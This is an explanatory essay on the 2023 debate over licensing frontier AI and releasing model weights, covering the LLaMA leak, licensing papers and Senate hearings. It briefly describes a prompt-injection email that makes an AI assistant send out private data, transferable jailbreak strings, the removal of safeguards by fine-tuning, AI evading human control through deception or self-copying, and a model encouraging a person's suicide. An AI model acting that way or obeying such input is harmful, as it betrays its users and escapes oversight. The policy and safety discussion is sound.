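# The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI and what they meant for releasing model weights

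## Model weights, hosted access and licences: the background

In 2023 AI researchers, company heads and two United States senators proposed that developers should need a government licence before making the most capable AI models widely available, and perhaps before building them. They were concerned about frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. No such scheme became law. Much of the debate was about whether a licensed developer could publish a model's weights, since revoking the licence would not recall the copies that thousands of people might already have made.

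### Weights and who holds them

A language model repeatedly predicts the next word in a sequence until it has produced a text. The weights are the numbers that determine each prediction. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The developer ends up with a long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them.

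LLaMA, the model at the centre of the 2023 dispute, came in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the two larger versions were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version is about 130 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive.

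Most of the expense of a model lies in producing its weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the main academic case for licensing, put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars and described running a finished one as vastly cheaper. Many more people could therefore afford to run such a model than to make one. They still needed suitable hardware, which for the largest models usually meant renting computers in the cloud.

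An open-weight release makes a model's weights available for anyone to download, whatever the terms of use. Many writers in 2023 called this "open-sourcing". Programmers often reserve that term for software that comes without restrictions on its use, so Anderljung and colleagues explained in a footnote that they meant any model freely available online, with or without restrictions.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back, because each download is a perfect copy and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. The developer also cannot see what anyone does with the model, because users run it on their own or rented machines and send no requests to the developer.

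Holders of the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples they choose. This can make the model better at a particular task or more willing to carry out requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. It is not quite clear from the reporting how hard this was in early 2023. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described turning LLaMA to harmful ends as merely a question of fine-tuning, but also said that this would take a fair amount of technical skill. Generating spam or disinformation did not require fine-tuning.

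The alternative to releasing the weights is hosted access, also called structured access. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a web page or an API (an application programming interface, through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers). Since every request passes through the developer's system, the developer can refuse a customer, keep records, look for patterns of abuse, quickly tighten a filter or switch the model off. GPT-3 and ChatGPT worked this way. The Decoder explained when LLaMA leaked that this arrangement let OpenAI control the applications and filter violent or sexual content.

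In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Later research suggests that the method does not match the larger model's capabilities. They put the result, Alpaca, online but soon took it down over concerns about cost and safety, which was easy because they were running it themselves. But as Anderljung and colleagues noted, the code and documentation for replicating Alpaca remained available on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone who had the LLaMA weights could use them to replicate the model.

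Hosted access does not give a developer full control either. Users find prompts that get round a model's safeguards, thieves may steal the weights, and competitors have commonly reproduced new results within a year or two. But a developer that discovers abuse of a hosted model can still change or withdraw it, which it cannot do with copies of weights it has already released.

### What a licence is

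US administrative law defines a licence almost as broadly as everyday speech, where it means a permission. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, a licence includes any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". Licensing includes denying, suspending and revoking a licence as well as granting one.

That list includes "registration", although in the AI debate the word usually meant a weaker duty to tell a public authority about a model or a developer, without needing its permission to proceed. Whether a scheme amounts to licensing therefore depends on whether the authority can refuse permission, not on what the scheme is called. A licence requirement makes the activity unlawful until permission is granted, whereas a developer under a pure registration duty may go ahead once it has filed the form.

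Governments can also leave people free to act, and deal with violations later. In after-the-fact enforcement, the law sets rules, and an authority investigates and penalises those who break them. Under liability, someone who has suffered harm can sue, and a court may order the party responsible to pay. This needs no specialised regulator, but it does need an identifiable defendant and proof that the defendant is answerable for the harm. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, their own summary of the longer paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open how far liability should complement regulation of frontier models, or in some contexts replace it.

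Medicines are a familiar example of a product that needs permission before sale, a requirement that American law introduced in stages. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, recounts that under the first federal law, of 1906, manufacturers did not have to submit anything before marketing a drug. To remove a drug from the market, the government had to prove that its labelling was false and misleading. After a 1912 amendment, it also had to prove intent to defraud where a label made false therapeutic claims. Officials took one seller to court over Banbar, a horsetail extract he promoted for diabetes, and showed the jury the death certificates of people with diabetes who had taken it, but the jury found for the seller.

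In 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed 107 people, Congress began requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe and file an application before marketing it. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act within a set time, the drug was approved automatically. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster in Western Europe, Congress required the FDA's specific approval, along with substantial evidence that the drug worked. This change matters a good deal in designing a licence, because delays at an overstretched regulator now kept drugs off the market instead of letting them through by default.

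Title 21 of the U.S. Code now prohibits anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. An applicant must submit full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety and effectiveness, along with its composition and the methods and facilities for making it. Registration is separate from approval, and the FDA warns companies that registering an establishment or listing a drug in its database does not mean the agency has approved either.

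Trials cannot reveal every effect of a drug, so the FDA monitors reports of harm after sales begin. It may then change the label, limit use or, in rare cases, have the drug withdrawn. According to a court opinion reproduced by Leagle, the manufacturer must first get notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Withdrawal is effective because patients use up their pills and need more, whereas model weights can be used indefinitely. If a regulator revoked the licence of a hosted model, the developer could shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model could stop distributing new copies, but every existing copy would still work.

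A licence can cover a product or the organisation behind it. For many years, American makers of biological products such as vaccines needed both an establishment licence and a product licence. The FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999) replaced the pair with a single application. For AI, a company licence would depend on the developer's security, procedures and record, and might cover several models. A model licence would depend on that model's test results. The choice affects how the release of weights is regulated, because a regulator that licenses companies might never examine an individual release unless the licence includes a condition about releases.

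Licences can also differ in when they are required. A development licence is permission to train a model, and a deployment licence is permission to make it widely available, much like approval to sell a drug. Either could apply to the company or to the model.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories could apply for a copy of the weights, and Meta would decide case by case. Recipients had to accept a noncommercial licence focused on research. This licence was a set of terms between Meta and its users, and no government was involved. Meta's reason for sharing the weights was that outsiders could not properly study bias, toxicity and false statements in large models without full access to them.

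The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a torrent of LLaMA appeared on the forum 4chan. A torrent lets users download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Instructions for downloading the weights soon appeared on GitHub, where someone also filed a request on Meta's research page to add the link. Some 4chan users claimed to be running the model on their own computers.

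Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* that Meta would continue its open research practices despite the leak. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness.

The leak mattered because the model was capable. It matched or beat much larger systems, including GPT-3, in benchmark tests, and CyberScoop called it the most powerful language model then available to the public. Fortune (2024) reported that it became popular with software developers, who liked that it was free and state-of-the-art.

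On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They were the two senior members of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They acknowledged that open models help research and competition, but said that developers could update and control centralised models more effectively, whereas open models "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors".

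The senators thought Meta shared responsibility for the leak because it should have known that the weights would spread once it handed them out with so little protection. By that reasoning, giving weights to a list of approved researchers comes close to publishing them, and a rule that covers only deliberate publication would not cover the LLaMA case.

They offered little evidence of actual harm. They reported that LLaMA would write a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused. The real-world uses they cited included automated conversations on the dating service Tinder and the troubled Alpaca chatbot, and they granted that the full scope of possible abuse remained to be seen. The letter was mostly about what might happen and about a decision a private company had made by itself.

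Several of the senators' questions anticipated the licensing debate. They asked what risk assessment Meta had carried out before the release, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead of handing over the weights. They also asked whether Meta had a policy for withholding a model that was highly capable at particular tasks or exceeded a certain size. The senators asked three months after the release, whereas a licensing authority would have asked beforehand and could have withheld permission until it had answers.

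Their letter came three weeks after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI agency. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to the open-source AI community, when Congress had made AI regulation a priority.

### The main events of 2023

- 24 February: Meta announces LLaMA and offers the weights to approved researchers.
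- 3 March: a torrent of the LLaMA weights appears on 4chan.
- 16 May: Altman testifies before the Senate subcommittee.
- 6 June: Blumenthal and Hawley write to Zuckerberg about the leak.
- July: Anderljung and 23 co-authors publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- 18 July: Meta announces Llama 2, this time with weights for general release.
- 25 July: the subcommittee hears the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei.
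- Early September: Blumenthal and Hawley announce their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which includes a licensing regime.
- 12 September: the subcommittee holds a hearing on AI legislation, with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the witnesses.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers of the largest models but no licence.

Two disputed points about the licensing proposals can be checked against their texts and the models of the time. The first is whether a developer could have met the conditions of a licence and still published the weights, or whether in practice only hosted models would have been licensed. The second is which open-weight models would have exceeded the proposed thresholds, whether based on a model's capabilities or on the computation used to train it.

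## The academic case for licensing frontier models

The senators implied in their letter that someone outside Meta should have examined LLaMA before the company released its weights. A month later, in July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest academic argument for such a check and sketched how a regulator might carry it out. They revised the paper that November.

The paper's 24 authors worked at research institutes, universities, a law firm and three companies that would probably have needed the licences: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Contributions ranged from writing the text to attending a workshop on a draft, and being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with every claim. In their summary of the paper, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards the companies and called the suspicion healthy. The paper presented licensing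 as one option among several, which only the highest-risk AI activities could warrant.

*Frontier AI Regulation* gave four examples of abilities that could threaten public safety: letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. According to the paper, no model in use in 2023 appeared to have these abilities, but it was prudent to assume that the next generation might. Its proposed rules would therefore apply to models that could turn out to be dangerous, before anyone knew whether they were. The paper left out specialised models, such as one built to find toxic molecules, because their makers can foresee the harm and more targeted laws can deal with it.

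### Why frontier models seemed hard to regulate

Developers may not know what their models can do. Anderljung and colleagues called this the unexpected capabilities problem. As a developer adds data and computation, a model's average error at predicting the next word falls quite smoothly and can be forecast, but particular skills are harder to forecast. Researchers had seen models fail at unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, and then found that larger models did both well.

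Researchers disagreed about whether skills really appear suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued in 2023 that the jumps were a mirage produced by all-or-nothing scoring. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement looks like a leap. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother score would predict them. This reply is reasonable, though it concedes part of the objection. The argument for testing depends only on the remaining point, that developers cannot yet forecast when a model will become good enough at something to matter.

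Models can also become more capable after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model with a calculator and a search engine does much better than the same model alone. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered a string of letters that made it malfunction. Tests before release can show some of what a model can do, but they cannot reliably rule out other behavior.

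The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a model from causing harm, even when they know what it can do. Some users find ways around a model's safeguards, and outsiders can attack someone else's assistant. For example, an email that looks innocent to its recipient might contain instructions that cause an AI email assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Developers also cannot always tell a good use from a bad one. A company newsletter and a propaganda campaign may need much the same help with writing, and editing a photograph of someone may be art or harassment depending on whether the person agreed.

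To illustrate what they called the proliferation problem, Anderljung and colleagues listed examples of capabilities spreading quickly. Nvidia published StyleGAN, which generates realistic human faces, in February 2019, and investigators found fake social media accounts using its pictures later that year. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better language model. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and then released their version openly. LLaMA's weights leaked online about a week after Meta announced the model. They cautioned that these cases were not necessarily typical and that some might be beneficial, as the protein model surely was. The examples are good evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that the spread does harm.

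The problems are worse in combination. If testers miss a dangerous ability and the developer publishes the weights, no one can withdraw the model once the ability is discovered. Industry regulators would not solve this, because they can supervise how hospitals or power companies use AI but not how criminals or hostile governments do. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to begin during a model's development and continue after its release.

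### From safety standards to enforcement

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier models: safety standards, information for regulators, and a way to make developers comply. AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, and consumer representatives would help write the standards, which governments could later turn into law. Regulators would learn about new models through registration, compulsory reporting, audits and protected whistleblowers.

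The proposed minimum standards were fairly uncontroversial. A developer would assess a model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably people could control it, have outside experts check the assessment, use the results to decide how to deploy the model, and keep watching for new risks. Anderljung and colleagues cited a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that the leading laboratories should assess risks before deployment, and the same share favoured outside audits. But the questions were about what laboratories should do, and a person could agree with all these practices without wanting a licence.

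The paper described voluntary certification as a useful way to encourage compliance, but probably insufficient for frontier models. A supervisory authority with legal powers could publicly name companies that broke the rules, fine them or shut them out of the market. The paper gave the hypothetical example of a company that repeatedly released models useful to cybercriminals, ignored the regulator's instructions and caused billions of dollars of damage. An authority could punish that company severely, but only after it had broken the rules. The paper proposed regulating only models capable of harm so serious that remedies after the event would not be enough.

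Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to published weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that liability is especially hard to enforce when a malicious stranger has misused the model. It also cannot compel compliance before deployment, so they concluded that only regulation could enforce safety requirements before a developer released a model openly.

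Neither group showed that a legal duty to test, backed by heavy fines, would fail to deter a large company. Their case is strongest where a single release could do irreversible harm too great for any company to pay for. It is weaker for fraud or spam, where a regulator can learn from early cases and tighten the rules.

### The licences and their preconditions

Anderljung and colleagues described a deployment licence that a developer could get only by showing that a new frontier model met the safety standards. The developer would keep the licence only while it continued to comply.

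They thought a development licence might be a useful complement, because thieves may steal a model, or an insider may leak it, before release. Companies also use new models internally and have paid workers test them, so it is hard to say exactly when deployment begins. A company might also never release a model, and instead use it to produce inventions that it then sells. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of each training run before starting it. The government could subsidise smaller developers so that these requirements did not keep them out.

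Other industries less often require permission at this early stage, but Anderljung and colleagues found two American precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly them, even for testing. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The pathogen rules are perhaps the closer match for model weights, since they control who may possess something dangerous and pass it on.

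A footnote in the paper quotes a much blunter statement about weights. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, wanted a licensing regime that would let the government say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". The paper itself does not go that far.

They also set conditions for moving to either kind of licence. Evidence had to show that the models could cause large-scale harm, and other kinds of regulation had to appear inadequate. Regulators needed good tests, which hardly existed in 2023, and enough expert staff to judge the results. Without such staff, regulators would depend on the companies' knowledge and might end up serving the companies' interests (regulatory capture). Hasty rules could also become hard to change, or hinder the safety research they were supposed to encourage.

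Anderljung and colleagues were confident that frontier AI needed regulation but unsure whether the regulation should include a licence. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. In the summary, they left open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible yet, and asked what governments should do in the meantime to prepare for one.

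### Four levels of risk

Anderljung and colleagues gave an example of how a regulator could tie the rules for deploying a model to its assessed risk. They expected a real scheme to need more detail.

| Result of the assessment | Rule for deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk extremely unlikely, even if users greatly enhance the model | No further restrictions from frontier AI regulation | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones |
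| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Possibly limits on transferring the weights to high-risk parties, and careful monitoring; after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the lowest level | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights |
| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | Strong safeguards, which may include identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some applications and strict monitoring | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity |
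| Severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | No deployment; protection against theft, and possibly deletion | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself |

The level would depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If instructions for making a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Assessors would also consider society's defences, so a model's risk could fall as these improved. It could also rise if users found a better way to fine-tune the model or connected it to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a light reassessment about every three months, and another before any large update.

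This part of the proposal assumes that the developer can still change how people use the model. The paper recommends that developers be able to withdraw a model at short notice, and suggests holding back an open release until it appears safe enough. None of the four rules mentions open release, though limits on fine-tuning are hard to reconcile with letting the public download a model.

### Open release in the licensing papers

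Anderljung and colleagues said that open release can be an important public good because it makes advanced AI cheaper to use and lets academics study larger models than they could otherwise afford, which helps the public hold developers to account. In the summary, they applied this praise specifically to models below the frontier and asked for more caution and restraint with frontier models.

The paper argued for caution about open release by analogy with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often keeps quiet until the company has had time to fix it. Similarly, the paper suggested that it might be prudent not to release potentially dangerous capabilities openly until developers could demonstrate that safe deployment was feasible. The wait for a software fix usually has a clear end, but it is less obvious what would end the wait for a dangerous model. Better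 defences elsewhere could help. For example, the paper mentioned that companies that make DNA to order should screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens.

Seger and colleagues took up this question at length later in 2023. Three of them, Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and Jonas Schuett, had also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their new paper argued that some highly capable models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". The group said they did not consider existing models too risky and were not predicting how risky the next generation would be. They preferred the term "highly capable" to "frontier" because a model that can help build a weapon remains dangerous after newer, more capable models appear.

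Programmers have long argued that publishing code makes it safer, because more people can find the flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues agreed that this generally holds for ordinary software but doubted that it would hold for highly capable models. Flaws in a model take a lot of work to understand and often have no simple fix, and malicious users have an incentive to keep the flawed version. Safeguards may also be very easy to remove. Deleting a single line of code turned off the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

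Publishing one model's weights can weaken the safeguards of others. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights were private. This is some of the firmest evidence in the paper, though it does not show that anyone suffered severe harm when the safeguards failed.

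Seger and colleagues had to rely more on forecasts when they discussed severe harm. They cited a report by Anthropic that models without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone would. Anthropic considered the effect probably small in 2023 but thought it could become substantial within two or three years. The company was describing its own tests and making a prediction, and the paper's case for restricting future releases depended a good deal on that prediction being roughly right.

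Seger and colleagues also asked how much the public would lose if developers kept the weights private. People who build applications would lose the most, since they benefit from adapting a model and testing it thoroughly. The loss to safety researchers would vary. Those who study the numbers inside a model need nearly complete access to it, but in 2023 their methods were not yet mature enough for the largest models, so open release of these would not have helped them much. Others only need to send a model questions and could use an API. Seger and colleagues doubted that open release does much to spread control over the most advanced AI, because few organisations can afford to train such models. A company that publishes its weights may even gain influence, as it can build outsiders' improvements into its own products.

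Seger and colleagues recommended several substitutes for open release. A developer could offer trusted researchers an API that allowed more extensive fine-tuning, or release gradually larger versions of a model and watch what people did with each. It could also let selected people download the weights. Meta had done this with LLaMA and the weights had leaked, so Seger and colleagues wanted careful vetting of recipients and a unique fingerprint in each copy, which might at least identify who leaked it. They acknowledged that these substitutes did not preserve all the benefits of open release.

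A developer that still wanted to publish a highly capable model would face a stricter risk assessment than it would for hosted access. Testers would need to fine-tune the model themselves, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same. Where users could easily remove a safeguard, it would be better for the model to lack the dangerous ability altogether. The company behind Stable Diffusion, for example, removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions. A developer that could do something similar for dangerous knowledge would have a much better argument for open release, because users would have less to unlock.

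Seger and colleagues said little about licensing itself. They listed it as one possible means of enforcement, alongside liability, fines and other penalties, and suggested that regulations might specify when a developer could release a model openly. They did not recommend a particular mix of these measures.

### Licensing the development of future systems

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2023) focused mainly on a different danger, that people might lose control of AI systems that pursue goals on their own. Its 25 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They first circulated the paper in October 2023 as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, and *Science* published it in May 2024.

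"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" said that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control. They should also be ready to halt development, control access to the systems and require security that could withstand state-backed hackers. These measures, including licensing, would last until adequate protections were ready. Because nobody knew how fast AI would improve, the paper called for strict rules that would take effect automatically when systems reached certain levels of ability and relax if progress slowed. It also said that small, predictable models and low-risk academic research should escape undue bureaucracy.

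Developers of frontier models would have to make a safety case, the engineering term for a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. To allow for this, they proposed a large margin of safety. The margin would have to be larger still for published weights, because nobody can withdraw them if a test missed something.

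The paper does not mention open release or model weights. Its security requirement would seem to rule out an open release while it applied, because it is hard to see how a developer could protect a system from state hackers and also let the public download it. But this is an inference, and Bengio and colleagues asked for the requirement only for exceptionally capable future systems.

Bengio and colleagues were the firmest of the three groups on licensing, telling governments to prepare to license the development of AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues discussed deployment licences first and considered development licences as a possible addition. They would have required a developer to show that it complied with a set of standards, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted it to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. A new kind of model might meet outdated standards and still fail this broader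 requirement.

Seger and colleagues were the most specific about weights. They wanted developers to compare the risks and benefits of each release, and they expected that some models too risky to publish at first could become safe to publish later. Academic support for restricting open release comes mainly from their paper, which takes no firm position on licensing. The paper that supports licensing most firmly does not discuss open release.

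### What the authors left unsettled

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their proposal, including disagreement among themselves about how to define a frontier model. Some preferred to cover any model that advanced the state of the art, because a regulator could identify such models without first deciding how dangerous they were. Their most concrete suggestion was a compute threshold, for example 10^26 FLOP, perhaps with minimal rules for open releases somewhat below it, but they did not commit to a figure.

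The approach also relied on frontier models remaining expensive. If millions of people could afford to make one, licensing developers would accomplish much less, and governments might do better to regulate harmful uses and strengthen society's defences. To discourage developers from moving to countries with looser rules, the authors suggested regulating which models people in a country could use, wherever the developer was based. That works less well for weights that anyone can download from abroad than for companies that want to sell a service in the country.

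Two further worries were that licences could strengthen the few companies able to obtain them, and that a government could abuse its authority over who may build advanced AI. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that competition policy, institutional checks and support for wide access to low-risk AI would limit both dangers, but they did not work out how. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom they had thanked for his feedback, made the risk of strengthening a few companies a central complaint in a published reply.

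The version of the Bengio paper that *Science* published in 2024 still included the call for governments to prepare for licensing. Bengio then chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on advanced AI, which has a section on how open-weight models affect the risks. According to a disclaimer, the review does not represent the views of its chair or its individual writers, so it does not show whether he still favoured licensing or what he thought about publishing weights.

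## The Senate hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Anderljung and colleagues thought governments might need to require licences later, once they had good tests and expert regulators. The idea got more support in the Senate. Blumenthal's subcommittee held AI hearings on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September 2023, and five of the six witnesses at the first two wanted some official check on powerful models before the public could use them. They disagreed more about open models. Altman promised to leave most of them alone, while Bengio suggested that governments stop companies from releasing any more large ones.

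### Altman's proposal

Altman was cautious at first, suggesting that the government might consider requiring licences and tests before companies built or released models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He was firmer when Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, questioned him. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He also agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away, even if that put a company out of business.

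Senator John Kennedy, another Republican, asked each witness to name two or three rules in plain English. Altman's answer, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, is the fullest version of his proposal. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. Before deployment, a model would have to pass specific safety tests, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would then audit whether it met the standards.

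Altman was less clear about when the tests would take place. Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman replied that what mattered was audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. Developers cannot test a model before training it, so he presumably meant checks on the developer or its previous model. He added that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it.

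Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for a technology this vast. When Altman suggested labelling images made by AI, she replied that labelling did not require an entire licensing scheme. Altman agreed. He said he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match or exceed people in every relevant ability, and not for what models could do at the time. He thought AGI might be a long way off. This put him closer to Anderljung and colleagues than his quick yes to Graham had suggested.

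Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, was often critical of companies like OpenAI but supported licensing too. He proposed a process like the FDA's, in which a developer would have to make a safety case explaining why a system's benefits outweighed its harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would review it. Marcus was mainly concerned about scale. He told Kennedy that if a company wanted to introduce something to 100 million people, somebody had to look at it first. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, "with authority to call things back". Kennedy called the safety review a good suggestion, though he was not sure he agreed with it.

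### What Altman promised smaller developers

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, said any law would have to define what it regulated, and asked Altman for a definition. Altman first said that a new law should not stop innovation in open-source models or by smaller companies and researchers working at a smaller scale, although some rules might still apply to them. Under his proposal, only systems above a certain threshold would need a licence.

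Altman suggested two ways to decide which models would need a licence. He said the easier one was a compute threshold, which regulators would have to adjust, for instance by lowering it as developers found more efficient ways to train models. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. The first would be a very low threshold if taken literally, since an advertisement can change someone's beliefs, though Altman said he was answering off the cuff.

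Ossoff then asked whether the law should forbid a capability itself or only the harmful act. Altman wanted limits on both what a deployed model can do and what it actually does. A developer that published a model's weights could impose only the first kind of limit, and users might remove it.

Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, was worried that a few companies would control the technology. Altman called the open-source community's work amazing, but expected that only relatively few providers would be able to make models at the leading edge. He saw some benefit in this, because the authorities would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus was more alarmed, and feared a combination of technocracy and oligarchy in which a small number of companies shaped people's beliefs using data that nobody else could inspect.

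Senator Peter Welch, a Democrat who wanted a new agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman worried first that it might slow American industry and let China or another country move ahead, and second that it might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, without slowing down startups or open-source projects. But he added that people could do great harm with a smaller model, and that its developers would still have to comply with some rules. Marcus said that heavy requirements could keep out small firms while achieving little. Critics later accused the large companies of seeking licences to keep out smaller competitors.

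Altman explicitly reassured small developers in his answers to several senators, but his assurances applied to models below the threshold, and he did not tell Ossoff or Welch what would happen to an open model that crossed it. Many of the safeguards he described depended on hosted access, since OpenAI could not monitor use or pull things back with weights on other people's computers. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that OpenAI's monitoring could detect someone generating large numbers of misleading election tweets, even if a single tweet would be acceptable. He told Hawley that the company sometimes had to pull things back after deployment.

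Marcus made the most specific complaints about open models. In his opening statement, he said an open-source language model seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide. The model had asked why they had not done it earlier, and never referred them for help. He also thought advertisers might one day use open models to target individuals much more precisely.

Marcus was most frightened by the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that let AI systems use the internet and work with program code. He wanted an outside agency to check the cybersecurity risks before anyone released such a product. He traced Auto-GPT to ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI had introduced only weeks earlier. If Auto-GPT relied on a hosted model, a rule about publishing weights would not have affected it, though a licence might have limited what outsiders could connect to that model.

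### Regulating uses, or letting people sue

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted what she called precision regulation, in which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would cover the uses most dangerous to people, and companies would have to assess their systems for bias and other effects before using them in such cases. She also wanted consumers to know when they were dealing with a machine. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other technology leaders had welcomed some oversight but cautioned against heavy-handed rules.

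Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed an agency for AI. She said she did not think so, because existing regulators already covered many of the issues. When he asked whether companies should need a licence to produce AI tools, she said that some potentially should. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could call a technology transformative and not want an agency for it. Booker questioned her more gently, and she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency to monitor AI. But when he asked her to endorse one, she spoke instead of giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate how AI is used.

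Hirono had a better objection to Montgomery's approach. The same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard to decide in advance which of its uses to regulate. This is one reason to regulate the developer. But a new agency would take time to set up, and Montgomery warned Welch that Congress might meanwhile fail to hold companies accountable for harm they were already causing. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, replied that existing regulators lacked money and many of the powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed.

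Hawley also distrusted federal agencies because he thought the last hundred years showed that the companies they were supposed to regulate usually ended up controlling them. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies, individually or in class actions. This would be quicker to set up than a licensing scheme because Congress would need to pass a statute but not create an agency. It would also let any company release a model without prior approval, though the company could be sued afterward if the model caused harm.

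Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, thought an agency could work if it had enough money and scientific expertise. Without them, he told the witnesses, "you guys will run circles around" the agency. He too worried that rules could help big companies grow and shut out new ones. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall large corporations ever asking the Senate for regulation. He asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad. Altman thought the United States might set standards that other countries would follow, because it had power over chip suppliers.

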